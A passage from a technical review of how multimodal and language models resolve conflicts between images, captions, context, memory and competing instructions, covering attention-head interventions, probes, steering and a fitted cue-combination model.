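The account also doesn't easily explain why related models disagree, because all three models in the study have separated keys. The size of the separation might explain it, but the ranking of the models changes between sets of measurements. In the first layer, the separation was larger in LLaVA-1.5 (0.94) than in Qwen2.5-VL (0.57), which fits LLaVA's stronger lean towards text. Another set, from an early layer, reverses the order, with 0.51 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.93 for Qwen2.5-VL.

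Zheng and colleagues then tried to bring the keys closer together. They fine-tuned models on the same data with ordinary LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, and with a version of LoRA that adjusts image keys and text keys separately and penalises the distance between them. They tested both on Deng and colleagues' pictures accompanied by irrelevant text. On everyday photographs, accuracy rose from 71.0 per cent with ordinary LoRA to 71.8 with the new version for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 71.8 to 72.2 for Qwen3-VL-8B. On web pages, where the task was to spot phishing, both models still failed nearly every time with the new version, although accuracy rose from 2.5 to 5.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 1.9 to 3.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

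The test provides little evidence about conflicts, because these gains are small and irrelevant text doesn't support a rival answer. It doesn't rule out the account either, because the new method only partly closed the gap. In Qwen2.5-VL's early layer, the statistic fell from 0.93 to 0.82 on one benchmark.

*Looking Beyond Text* (2024) also proposes an architectural remedy, separate attention for pictures and text, but attributes the bias to the imbalance between text and pictures in training, much as Deng and colleagues do. It notes that Chameleon, which was pretrained on balanced amounts of text and image tokens, shows much less bias. This explanation is compatible with the one based on mismatched keys. If training on text shapes the queries, an imbalance in the data could affect the model's answers through that mismatch.

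Few other experiments change the architecture while keeping the data fixed. The main exception is model size, which varies across the Pythia models while their training data stays the same. Nobody seems to have trained vision-language models with different image encoders or connectors on the same data and then given them contradictory captions. For conflicts between context and memory, nobody seems to have compared released-scale models that share training data but differ in architecture beyond size. Architecture could therefore explain much more of the disagreement between siblings than these experiments show, or hardly any of it.

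### Inside a model that sees a false caption

Researchers can look for where an existing model settles a conflict instead of training new models. A transformer processes its input in layers, and at each layer every token has a vector of numbers called activations. Each layer has several copies of the attention mechanism, called heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. A small network called an MLP then transforms each token's vector separately. Most studies concentrate on the vector at the last token of the prompt because it determines how the answer begins.

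When a picture had a false caption, the four models Hua and colleagues tested had the information they needed to answer correctly but often didn't use it. The researchers checked whether the models had registered the picture by using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. After the early layers, probes could identify both the picture's label and the caption's label with high accuracy in all four models. Another probe could detect whether the picture and caption agreed, with nearly 100 per cent accuracy in the final layers.

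Hua and colleagues then examined which source dominated the activations. They clustered the activations for many conflicts without using the labels, and measured how well the clusters matched the pictures' labels and the captions' labels. If the activations for all dog photographs fall together whatever their captions, for example, the picture dominates. The researchers subtracted the misleading source's score from the requested source's score. This difference had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy across combinations of model, dataset and question.

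The correlation comes from the final layer, which limits what it can explain. A model about to write "cat" should have activations similar to those before its other "cat" answers, so the clusters partly reflect the behaviour they are supposed to explain. How the clusters change across layers is more informative. When Qwen2.5-VL was asked about the picture, its activations shifted from grouping by caption to grouping by picture on Pascal VOC, where it usually answered correctly. On CIFAR-100, where it usually failed, they stayed grouped by caption.

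To find out what causes the reorganisation, Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of one attention head at a time by a constant and watched the answers change. They found "router" heads in Qwen2.5-VL, which favour whichever source the question names, and "promotion" heads, which always favour the same source. The table shows the model's accuracy after they multiplied the output of one head of each kind by ten:

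| Amplified head | Pascal VOC, asked about image | Pascal VOC, asked about caption | CIFAR-10, asked about image | CIFAR-10, asked about caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 86.0% | 34.5% | 98.3% |
| Router | 95.2% | 92.3% | 44.5% | 98.1% |
| Image promotion | 96.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% | 90.5% |
| Caption promotion | 73.5% | 96.3% | 24.8% | 99.3% |

Only the head's output changed, so this is evidence that the head affects the model's choice. The same model contains heads that push towards the picture and heads that push towards the caption, which suggests that a sibling with slightly stronger caption heads could trust the two sources in the opposite order. But no single head controls the choice. Even with the image head amplified tenfold, the model named the picture correctly in fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 conflicts. Amplifying a head that much also takes the network well outside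 its normal operation, so the result shows what the head can do, not how much it usually contributes.

The CLEVR-CONFLICT experiments also point to MLPs. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into a provisional answer. LLaVA-v1.6's answer settled in the middle of the network, while Qwen2.5-VL's switched sharply in the late layers. Replacing the MLP outputs where each model's answer settled made Qwen follow the picture in 73.3 per cent of the cases where it had followed the text, compared with only 23.4 per cent for LLaVA.

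The paper attributes this gap to architecture, with the choice concentrated in a few layers in Qwen and spread more widely in LLaVA. Another possible reason is that Qwen's text-following cases were easier to flip. Qwen followed the picture in 80.7 per cent of conflicts, so at most 19.3 per cent were text-following cases, and many of those may have been close calls. LLaVA followed the picture in only 9.2 per cent, so its text-following cases include nearly all conflicts. As a share of all conflicts, the replacement flipped at most about 14 per cent in Qwen and 21 per cent in LLaVA. Comparing cases with similar values of s, the log-probability difference, would show whether the choice is in fact more concentrated in Qwen.

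The MLPs also don't settle conflicts on their own, since they reinforced expectations learned from language only when conflicting text in the prompt activated them.

Lietzow and colleagues tested three families of vision-language models on pictures that contradict a model's memory, such as a blue strawberry. The models gave the picture's answer by default, and gave the usual colour only if a small set of attention heads supplied it from memory. The same heads were at work in conflicts about shapes and unnatural surroundings. Weaker memory heads could explain why the smaller Qwen2.5-VL gave the usual colour less often than the larger one, but that is only a guess. The researchers intervened only at the last token, so they may have underestimated components that act earlier, while the model processes the picture.

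### The same heads before and after tuning

Most of these studies examine one model at a time. Pandere and colleagues instead compared siblings, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B. As described earlier, tuning made all three much less likely to accept a terse false claim. The researchers asked whether tuning had created new mechanisms for resolving conflicts or changed the influence of existing ones.

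For each attention head, they estimated how much a small change in its output would shift s between the context's answer and memory's answer. They then listed the most important heads in each version and measured the overlap, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. If two lists of ten share eight heads, they contain twelve different heads, so the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. The average overlap across the kinds of head was 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma. The overlap between two random lists of ten would rarely exceed 0.05.

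Pandere and colleagues checked that these heads really matter by ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what changes. They replaced the outputs of the five heads that most favoured the context with their average values. The table shows how often each model followed the false claim before and after:

| Model | Base, before | Base, after | Tuned, before | Tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
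| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 24% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87% | 4% | 37% | 3% |

Disabling five random heads from the same part of the network changed these rates by an average of at most 3 points. Disabling the chosen heads reduced context-following by far fewer percentage points in the tuned models than in the base models, mainly because the tuned models followed the context less to begin with. It removed 46, 64 and 95 per cent of context-following in the base models and 38, 55 and 92 per cent in the tuned ones, so the heads are evidently about as important after tuning as before.

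Tuning can reverse a trust ordering just by changing the strength of existing heads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the context heads add 3.0 to s and the memory heads subtract 2.5. Then s is +0.5 and the model follows the context. If tuning weakens the context heads by 30 per cent, they add only 2.1, s becomes −0.4, and the tuned sibling follows memory.

Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning "gates" the existing heads and doesn't replace them. Their evidence that tuning kept the existing heads is strong, but their evidence that it changed the heads themselves is weaker. Each head acts on activations from earlier layers, so tuning could have changed those layers and left the heads as they were. The connections between components overlapped less than the heads did, at 0.61 for Llama, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen, which is consistent with this possibility. Copying the important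 heads' weights from the tuned model into the base model would test it. If the base model then rejected terse claims, the change would be in the heads.

The comparison also covers a narrow set of cases. Between 61 and 70 per cent of the prompts were about athletes and their sports, and tuning moved all three families in the same direction. The Instruct and Reasoning versions of Ministral 3, which moved in opposite directions from the same base, would be a more informative pair to compare.

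### Reading the winner and changing it

Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10 per cent of conflicts, but its activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, could be used to predict which instruction it would follow. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on these activations, and the best was right 97 per cent of the time on balanced samples. A classifier given only the pair of instructions, their placement and the wording was right 80 per cent of the time, so the activations contained a good deal of information that these surface features didn't.

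For two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, the best probes predicted the outcome correctly 95 and 93 per cent of the time, compared with 75 and 77 per cent from surface features. But these probes used activations from after generation had begun (Qwen's last generated token and gpt-oss's first), so they don't show that the outcome was as predictable beforehand. One of these models has a negative System Authority Delta and the other a positive one, so being able to predict the outcome from activations doesn't distinguish models that respect the system message from models that don't.

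The probes also do not seem to have found a general signal that the system message prevails. On Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on one category of conflict, such as formatting, averaged 50 per cent on other categories, which is chance. On gpt-oss-20b they averaged 56 per cent. The activations may mostly encode features of the reply, such as Spanish or bullet points, rather than which message the model is obeying.

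A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can try to change the model's choice by adding a vector in that direction while it writes, which is called steering. Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on four pairs of instructions, each tested both ways round. They trained a probe on each pair and used the average of the four directions. Among coherent replies, the share that followed the system message rose from 13.2 to 53.0 per cent.

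On two of the pairs (bulleted or numbered lists, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings"), the steered model usually followed the system message whichever instruction it contained, which a simple push towards one kind of output couldn't achieve. But with JSON and plain English, steering worked when the system message required plain English and failed almost completely when it required JSON. Steering also succeeded in only one direction with past and present tense, and some of that success was spurious because the checker counted future-tense replies as present tense. Steering sometimes damaged the content too. In one reply, the steered model began with "Hello", as the system message required, then said it couldn't engage in conversation, and then explained photosynthesis.

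The direction that best separated the two outcomes was almost useless for steering, raising the rate only to 15.6 per cent. One reason is that its formula, in the simplest case, divides the average difference between the outcomes in each dimension by the variance, so noisy dimensions count for less. Suppose the outcomes differ by 4 in a noisy dimension with a variance of 4, and by 0.5 in a quiet dimension with a variance of 0.01. The weights are then 1 and 50. The quiet dimension predicts the outcome very well, but steering along this direction barely changes the noisy dimension, where the outcomes differ most.

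Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, had already found a similar problem with the same model. Probes could again predict which instruction would win, and the probe direction for conflicts between system and user was unrelated to the directions for conflicts settled by social cues, such as a majority's opinion against a minority's. Llama follows social cues much more readily than system messages, so Zeng tried to strengthen the system message by adding the difference between the average activations in the two kinds of conflict.

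In a test with one question, strong steering made the answers shorter when the system message asked for fewer than five words, as intended. It also made them shorter when the system message asked for more than 30 words and the user asked for fewer than five. Zeng interprets this as a boost to instruction-following, regardless of who gives the instructions. The steering could equally have pushed the model towards short answers, since a random vector also shortened them in the first case.

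### From where to why

A successful intervention on a component doesn't show which part of training produced it. Qwen2.5-VL's caption-promotion head, for example, might have existed in the language model before it was trained on images, formed when the developers added images, or become important during instruction tuning. Repeating the amplification on checkpoints from each stage would help distinguish these possibilities. Pandere and colleagues' comparison does this for one step and shows that the heads existed before instruction tuning, but it can't identify what in the pretraining data produced them.

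Kim and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies come closest to connecting training data with mechanism, because errors in the training text shifted their small transformer's attention away from the answer in the paragraph. Nobody seems to have done the same with a model large enough to have the heads described here.

Findings about one kind of conflict may not transfer to another. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) used the same kind of probe on conflicts between image and text, image and memory, and text and memory. Steering with the probes affected all three, but the paper warns that this does not mean they have the same mechanism. If the mechanisms differ, two siblings could resolve conflicts between an image and its caption in the same way and still resolve conflicts between a document and their memory in opposite ways.

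## What predicts which source a model will follow

Researchers can predict fairly well which source a vision-language model will follow by showing it each source alone, measuring how far each one moves its answer, and combining the measurements. They don't need to look inside the model or know anything about its training. Barua and colleagues have taken this approach furthest. Their method separates evidence strength from source weight, so it can show which of the two makes two sibling models disagree.

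### Combining evidence with Bayes' rule

Suppose a passage supports the answer a_T and a picture supports a_V. With both sources in the prompt, the log-probability difference is

s = log P(a_T | text, picture) − log P(a_V | text, picture)

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given some evidence is proportional to the answer's probability beforehand times the probability of that evidence if the answer is right. Applying this to both answers gives

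s = log [P(text, picture | a_T) / P(text, picture | a_V)] + π₀

where π₀, the prior, is the score when the model sees only the question.

The next step is to assume that the text and the picture are independent pieces of evidence once the answer is fixed. This would be wrong if, for example, someone wrote the passage while looking at a blurred copy of the picture, because both could then mislead in the same way. If the assumption holds, the first term splits in two:

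s = e_T + e_V + π₀

Here e_T and e_V are the evidence strengths of the text and the picture, and e_V is usually negative because the picture supports the other answer. When the prompt contains only one source, the same reasoning gives that source's evidence strength plus the prior, so the single-source check subtracts the prior.

This formula describes an observer who counts each source as much in a conflict as when it is alone. Barua and colleagues allow for models that don't by giving each source a weight:

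s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

In the earlier question about the sky, the prior is −0.5 and the passage is worth +3 towards "gray". If the picture is worth −2 and both weights are 1, then s = 3 − 2 − 0.5 = +0.5, so the model favours "gray". A sibling with the same evidence but weights of 0.5 for text and 0.8 for pictures has s = 1.5 − 1.6 − 0.5 = −0.6, so it favours "blue".

### Testing the rule on unseen combinations

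Barua and colleagues tested the rule on 2,765 conflicts from three datasets: 1,000 about scanned documents (DocVQA), 1,000 about everyday photographs (VQAv2) and 765 about real-world scenes such as roads (RealworldQA). In one document conflict, the scan shows invoice number 100001 but the passage gives 52479.

They varied each source's reliability across six levels, blurring the picture by 0 to 32 pixels and replacing 0 to 100 per cent of the passage's words with random ones. Combining these levels gave 36 versions of each conflict. They fitted the weights separately for each model and dataset, using only the 11 versions in which at least one source was intact. They then predicted s for new conflicts in the other 25 versions, where both sources were damaged.

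The table compares the fitted rule with two simpler ones. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a rule that does no better than always guessing the average.

| Model | Follow the more confident source | Both weights fixed at 1 | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

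Under the "more confident source" rule, a model shown text with a score of +3 and a picture with a score of −2.9 should give +3. The models' scores usually fell between those of the two sources, which is good evidence that they blend the sources but weaker evidence about which source wins. With equal weights and a prior of zero, the blended sum has the same sign as the stronger source, so both rules pick the same winner. They can pick different winners when the weights are unequal, which is the case that matters most for sibling models.

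More complicated rules hardly helped. Letting one source's influence depend on the strength of the other raised R² by at most 0.001. In a related test that used all 36 versions for fitting, a random forest, which can learn almost any relationship between its inputs and s, gained at most 0.015. Gemma's lower score is therefore probably due to some other influence on its choice that the three measurements don't capture, rather than to the way they were combined.

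Barua and colleagues then tested whether the weights reflected the models themselves or the particular way the inputs had been degraded. They blacked out part of each picture instead of blurring it, and had a language model rewrite each passage to make it progressively less informative. For example, a description of a clearly visible "Rossignol" on a skier's equipment was reworded to mention partial lettering, then a French brand, and finally just the slope. The old weights predicted the new scores almost as well as refitted ones, with R² within 0.021 for all four models.

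### Two siblings, one set of documents

On clean documents, Qwen2.5-VL-3B leans towards the text and Qwen3.5-4B leans slightly towards the picture. They are two generations of one family, but their developer hasn't published the training data, so it is only an assumption that the data is similar.

To see why they differ, we can set the prior aside and compare what each source contributes. Multiplying the weight ratio (β_T/β_V) by the evidence ratio (the average strength of the text divided by that of the picture) shows how many times as much the text contributes:

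| Model | Weight ratio | Evidence ratio | Text contribution relative to picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.063 | 1.36 | 1.45 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.661 | 1.44 | 0.95 |

The text outweighs the picture by 45 per cent in the older model, while the picture slightly outweighs the text in the newer one. The evidence ratios are similar, and the newer model's favours the text slightly more, so the difference comes from the weights. If the models exchanged weight ratios, the overall ratio of text to picture would fall to 0.90 in the older model and rise to 1.53 in the newer one, and each would follow the source that the other follows now.

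The newer model's result is close to a tie. Its prior on these documents favours the text's answer by an average of 0.17, which moves the predicted average from −0.12 to +0.05. The older model's predicted average is about +1, so its lean towards the text is much less likely to reverse.

A model can also give pictures more weight and still follow the text. Qwen3.5-4B does this on the other two datasets. Its weight ratio stays well below 1, but the evidence ratio rises to 2.03 on everyday photographs and 2.88 on real-world scenes, so the text contributes 1.14 and 1.94 times as much as the picture. The text usually provides stronger evidence because the passages state their answer in words, while the model has to work out the answer from the picture. Apparent "blind faith in text" may therefore be a reasonable response to a clear passage and a hard picture.

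Evidence strength measures what a particular model gets out of the picture, so a sibling with a better image encoder would have stronger visual evidence from the same file. Training can affect both parts of the rule.

The weights also differ by size within some families. The table gives β_T/β_V for the three pairs in which Barua and colleagues tested two sizes:

| Model | Documents | Photographs | Real-world scenes |
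|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.06 | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.27 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

In Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, the larger sibling gives text less weight relative to images on every dataset. In Qwen3.5, size makes almost no difference. So when larger models follow images more often, better image perception may be only part of the reason. The exact ratios of text weight to image weight are uncertain because they depend on how the rule is fitted. Fitting it to averages instead of individual conflicts lowers Qwen2.5-VL-3B's ratio for real-world scenes from 1.44 to 1.09. With either method, the larger Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models have lower ratios than their smaller siblings.

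### Relative uncertainty

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already separated a model's ability to read each source from its preference between them in *When Modalities Conflict*, by varying uncertainty instead of evidence strength. They asked models for the colour of a shape in pictures that ranged from one clear square to a small, partly hidden one among many distractors. The conflicting text ranged from "The square is blue" to a statement that the square is the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings.

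They measured uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the tokens that could begin the answer. It is near zero when one token has almost all the probability. With each source shown alone, the relative uncertainty is

ΔH = 2(H_text − H_picture) / (H_text + H_picture)

If the text has an entropy of 0.2 and the picture 0.6, then ΔH = −1, meaning the model is much surer of the text. All six models tested, from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families, became steadily less likely to follow the text as ΔH rose.

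The models differed in their balance point, the value of ΔH at which they followed each source half the time. A model with a balance point of −0.5 would usually follow the text in this example, while one with a balance point of −1.2 would usually follow the picture. The Qwen models had negative balance points, so they followed the picture unless the text was clearly easier. The LLaVA models' balance points were near or above zero.

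Qwen2-VL followed the picture more often overall than Qwen2.5-VL, but mainly because more of these particular pictures were easier for it than the text. Qwen2.5-VL had the more negative balance point, so it kept following pictures even when the text was considerably easier. This agrees with the earlier test by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, in which every model could read both sources well and Qwen2.5-VL followed the picture far more often.

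Weight ratios imply a balance point too. If we ignore the prior, Qwen3.5-4B favours neither source in a document when the text's evidence is 1/0.661, or about 1.5, times as strong as the picture's. But the two methods sometimes show different preferences for the same model. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL clearly preferred pictures, while Barua and colleagues' weight ratios for it range from 0.97 to 1.45, which is neutral or favours text. The two studies used different materials and measures, so a preference found with coloured shapes may not hold for invoices.

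### Damaging one source at a time

A small loss of evidence in one source can change which source a model follows, even when the model can still read the weakened one. In *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026), blurring a picture reduced a Qwen3 model's accuracy only gradually when there was no text. When a conflicting text was present, the same blur caused a sharp switch from the picture's answer to the text's. The additive rule explains this. If the text contributes +2 and the picture −2.5, the sum is negative and the model follows the picture. If blur weakens the picture's contribution to −1.5, the sum becomes positive and the model follows the text, even though it could still read the picture on its own.

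How much a model responds to damage also depends on the task. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) compared damage to images with damage to text on two kinds of conflict. For arithmetic, they paired an image of one word problem with the text of another, using problems from GSM8K and SVAMP. For the second kind, they paired 229 real charts with written reports that supported a different answer to the same question. They blurred and added noise to the image, or deleted and replaced characters in the text, while leaving the other source clean.

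The table shows how much further each model moved away from damaged text than from a damaged picture, in log-probability per answer token. A negative number means damaging the picture had the larger effect.

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | +1.11 | +1.39 | −1.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.06 | −0.73 | −1.36 |
| Idefics3-8B | +3.88 | +6.00 | −2.18 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +1.95 | +3.52 | −1.16 |
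| LLaVA-1.6-7B | +0.62 | +1.23 | −0.28 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | +1.31 | +3.55 | −0.96 |

Five of the six models responded more to damaged text than to damaged pictures on arithmetic, and all six responded more to damaged pictures on charts. The exception, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, showed almost no difference on GSM8K and responded more to damaged pictures on SVAMP, where its relative Qwen2-VL-2B behaved like the other models. Judging by their written answers, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash also responded more to damaged pictures on charts. GPT-5.6-Luna responded more to damaged text on arithmetic, as most of the other models did.

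This reversal rules out the simple account that each model always reacts more to damage in one kind of source. It doesn't show that the source weights changed between tasks. On GSM8K, LLaVA-OneVision moved by only 0.02 when the picture became hard to read, compared with 2.75 on charts. The model may have given the picture little weight, or it may have got so little evidence from the clean picture that making it hard to read removed almost none.

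Ghosh and colleagues tried to adjust for unequal damage by dividing each shift by the accuracy the model lost when it had only the damaged source. The reversal remained, which makes unequal damage a less likely explanation. But each estimate used only three levels of damage, and accuracy is a coarse measure of evidence. Measuring s for each source alone at every level, as Barua and colleagues did, would be a better test.

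The tasks also differ in whether the sources contradict each other. The chart and its report disagree about the same question, whereas the two arithmetic sources pose separate problems, and the model has to choose which to solve. The reversal doesn't require the chart's graphics, since it persisted when the researchers replaced each chart with a picture of a table containing the same numbers.

### The same conflict in different tasks

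In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) studied conflicts between context and memory by keeping the disputed facts the same and changing what the model had to do with them. They first identified what each of six models believed by asking in several ways and keeping only consistent answers. They then supplied passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly, such as one that attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party.

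Contradictions between the passage and the model's memory made little difference when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage, but a large difference when the task was to answer only from memory. On the memory task, GPT-5.2 was right 89.2 per cent of the time when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7 per cent when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8 per cent when the contradiction was absurd. Memory also interfered when GPT-5.2 was told to answer only from the passage. It scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its memory.

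As with pictures and captions, telling a model which source to use didn't stop the other one from influencing the answer, but the task seems to change how much a passage counts. When Sun and colleagues repeated a contradictory passage several times, models got better at answering from the passage without becoming much worse at answering from memory. If repetition only added evidence, and the passage counted equally in both tasks, it should have pulled the answers towards the passage in both.

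Nobody seems to have fitted the cue-combination rule to such conflicts. The rule would need some changes, because memory enters the formula through the prior, not as a separate source. Before reading anything, a model might have s = −6 for London over Warsaw as the capital of Poland, so a false sentence would have to add more than 6 for the model to prefer London. Barua and colleagues fixed the prior's weight at 1. When they let it vary, it stayed close to 1 for three models but fell to between 0.53 and 0.66 for Qwen3.5-4B, so that model gave its prior less weight once it had evidence. They didn't vary the priors deliberately, and many of their questions are about things no model could have memorised, such as an invoice number.

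### Predicting conflicts between instructions

No fully comparable work exists on conflicts between system and user messages. In the nearest work, Laddha and colleagues asked whether the results of two-way conflicts can predict which instruction wins when three or five conflict. They used Luce's choice rule, which gives each instruction a strength and makes its chance of winning equal to its share of the total strength. Two instructions with strengths of 3 and 2 would win 60 and 40 per cent of the time. Adding a third with a strength of 1 would change the chances to 50, 33 and 17 per cent.

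In one version, the logarithm of an instruction's strength is the sum of two numbers, one for its position and one for its source, such as the developer, the user or a tool. The cue-combination rule similarly adds up contributions to a difference in log-probability. The researchers fitted the position and source numbers to pairs of instructions and tested the predictions on larger sets, much as Barua and colleagues tested theirs on unseen combinations of damage.

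Adding the source improved the forecasts for both gpt-oss models and in 10 of 14 tests of Qwen 3.5 models, which the researchers ran with and without reasoning. For Qwen 3, it helped in only 3 of 10 tests. Knowing whether an instruction came before or after the task improved the forecasts every time. An instruction that comes after the task may look like a correction of the task.

These strengths don't separate evidence from weight, because they are inferred only from which instruction wins. An equivalent of the single-source test would be hard to build from following rates, since the models that Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested nearly always obeyed a lone instruction. But *Control Illusion* measures an approximate equivalent of the prior, "constraint bias", which is a model's preference between two conflicting instructions when the prompt gives neither priority. For example, a model might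 tend to answer in English whichever language has priority.

### Fitted weights and their causes

The main limit of the cue-combination model is that its weights come from observing the behaviour they help predict. Researchers can predict how a model will settle new conflicts after watching it settle others, but they can't predict a new sibling's trust ordering nearly as well, because they don't yet know how much weight it gives each source. Setting both weights to 1 requires no observed conflicts, but it gave an R² of only 0.48 to 0.72. Barua and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't explain why models weigh text and pictures differently, so nobody can yet calculate the weights from a model's architecture or training data.

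The rule also has no term for the order of picture and text, so its fitted weights apply only to prompts with the picture before the text. Li and colleagues found that moving the picture after the text shifted Qwen2.5-VL-3B's log-odds towards the picture's answer by an average of 0.65 on one dataset and 1.07 on another. Their score isn't quite the same as s, but shifts of this size could cancel the model's average lean towards the text on documents.

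Order affects some model families more than others. When Lee and colleagues gave models the same evidence as both text and an image of text, the Qwen and InternVL families on average favoured whichever version came last, while another family favoured the image more consistently. To cover both layouts, the cue-combination rule would probably need separate weights for each.

Experiments with robots suggest how training might set the weights. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, studied robot controllers that take both camera images and written instructions. In some training scenes, only the instruction identified the task. In others, the layout of the objects identified it too. A controller trained on both kinds of scene carried out the instructed task in 98 per cent of trials where it needed the instruction, but in none where the layout indicated a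 different task.

The controller could clearly read instructions, but it had learned to ignore them in scenes where they had been redundant, as the earlier example of two cues that always agree would suggest. A controller from another family followed the instruction in 28 per cent of the same conflicts, so redundancy doesn't always reduce a source's weight to zero. Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference to the training recipe.
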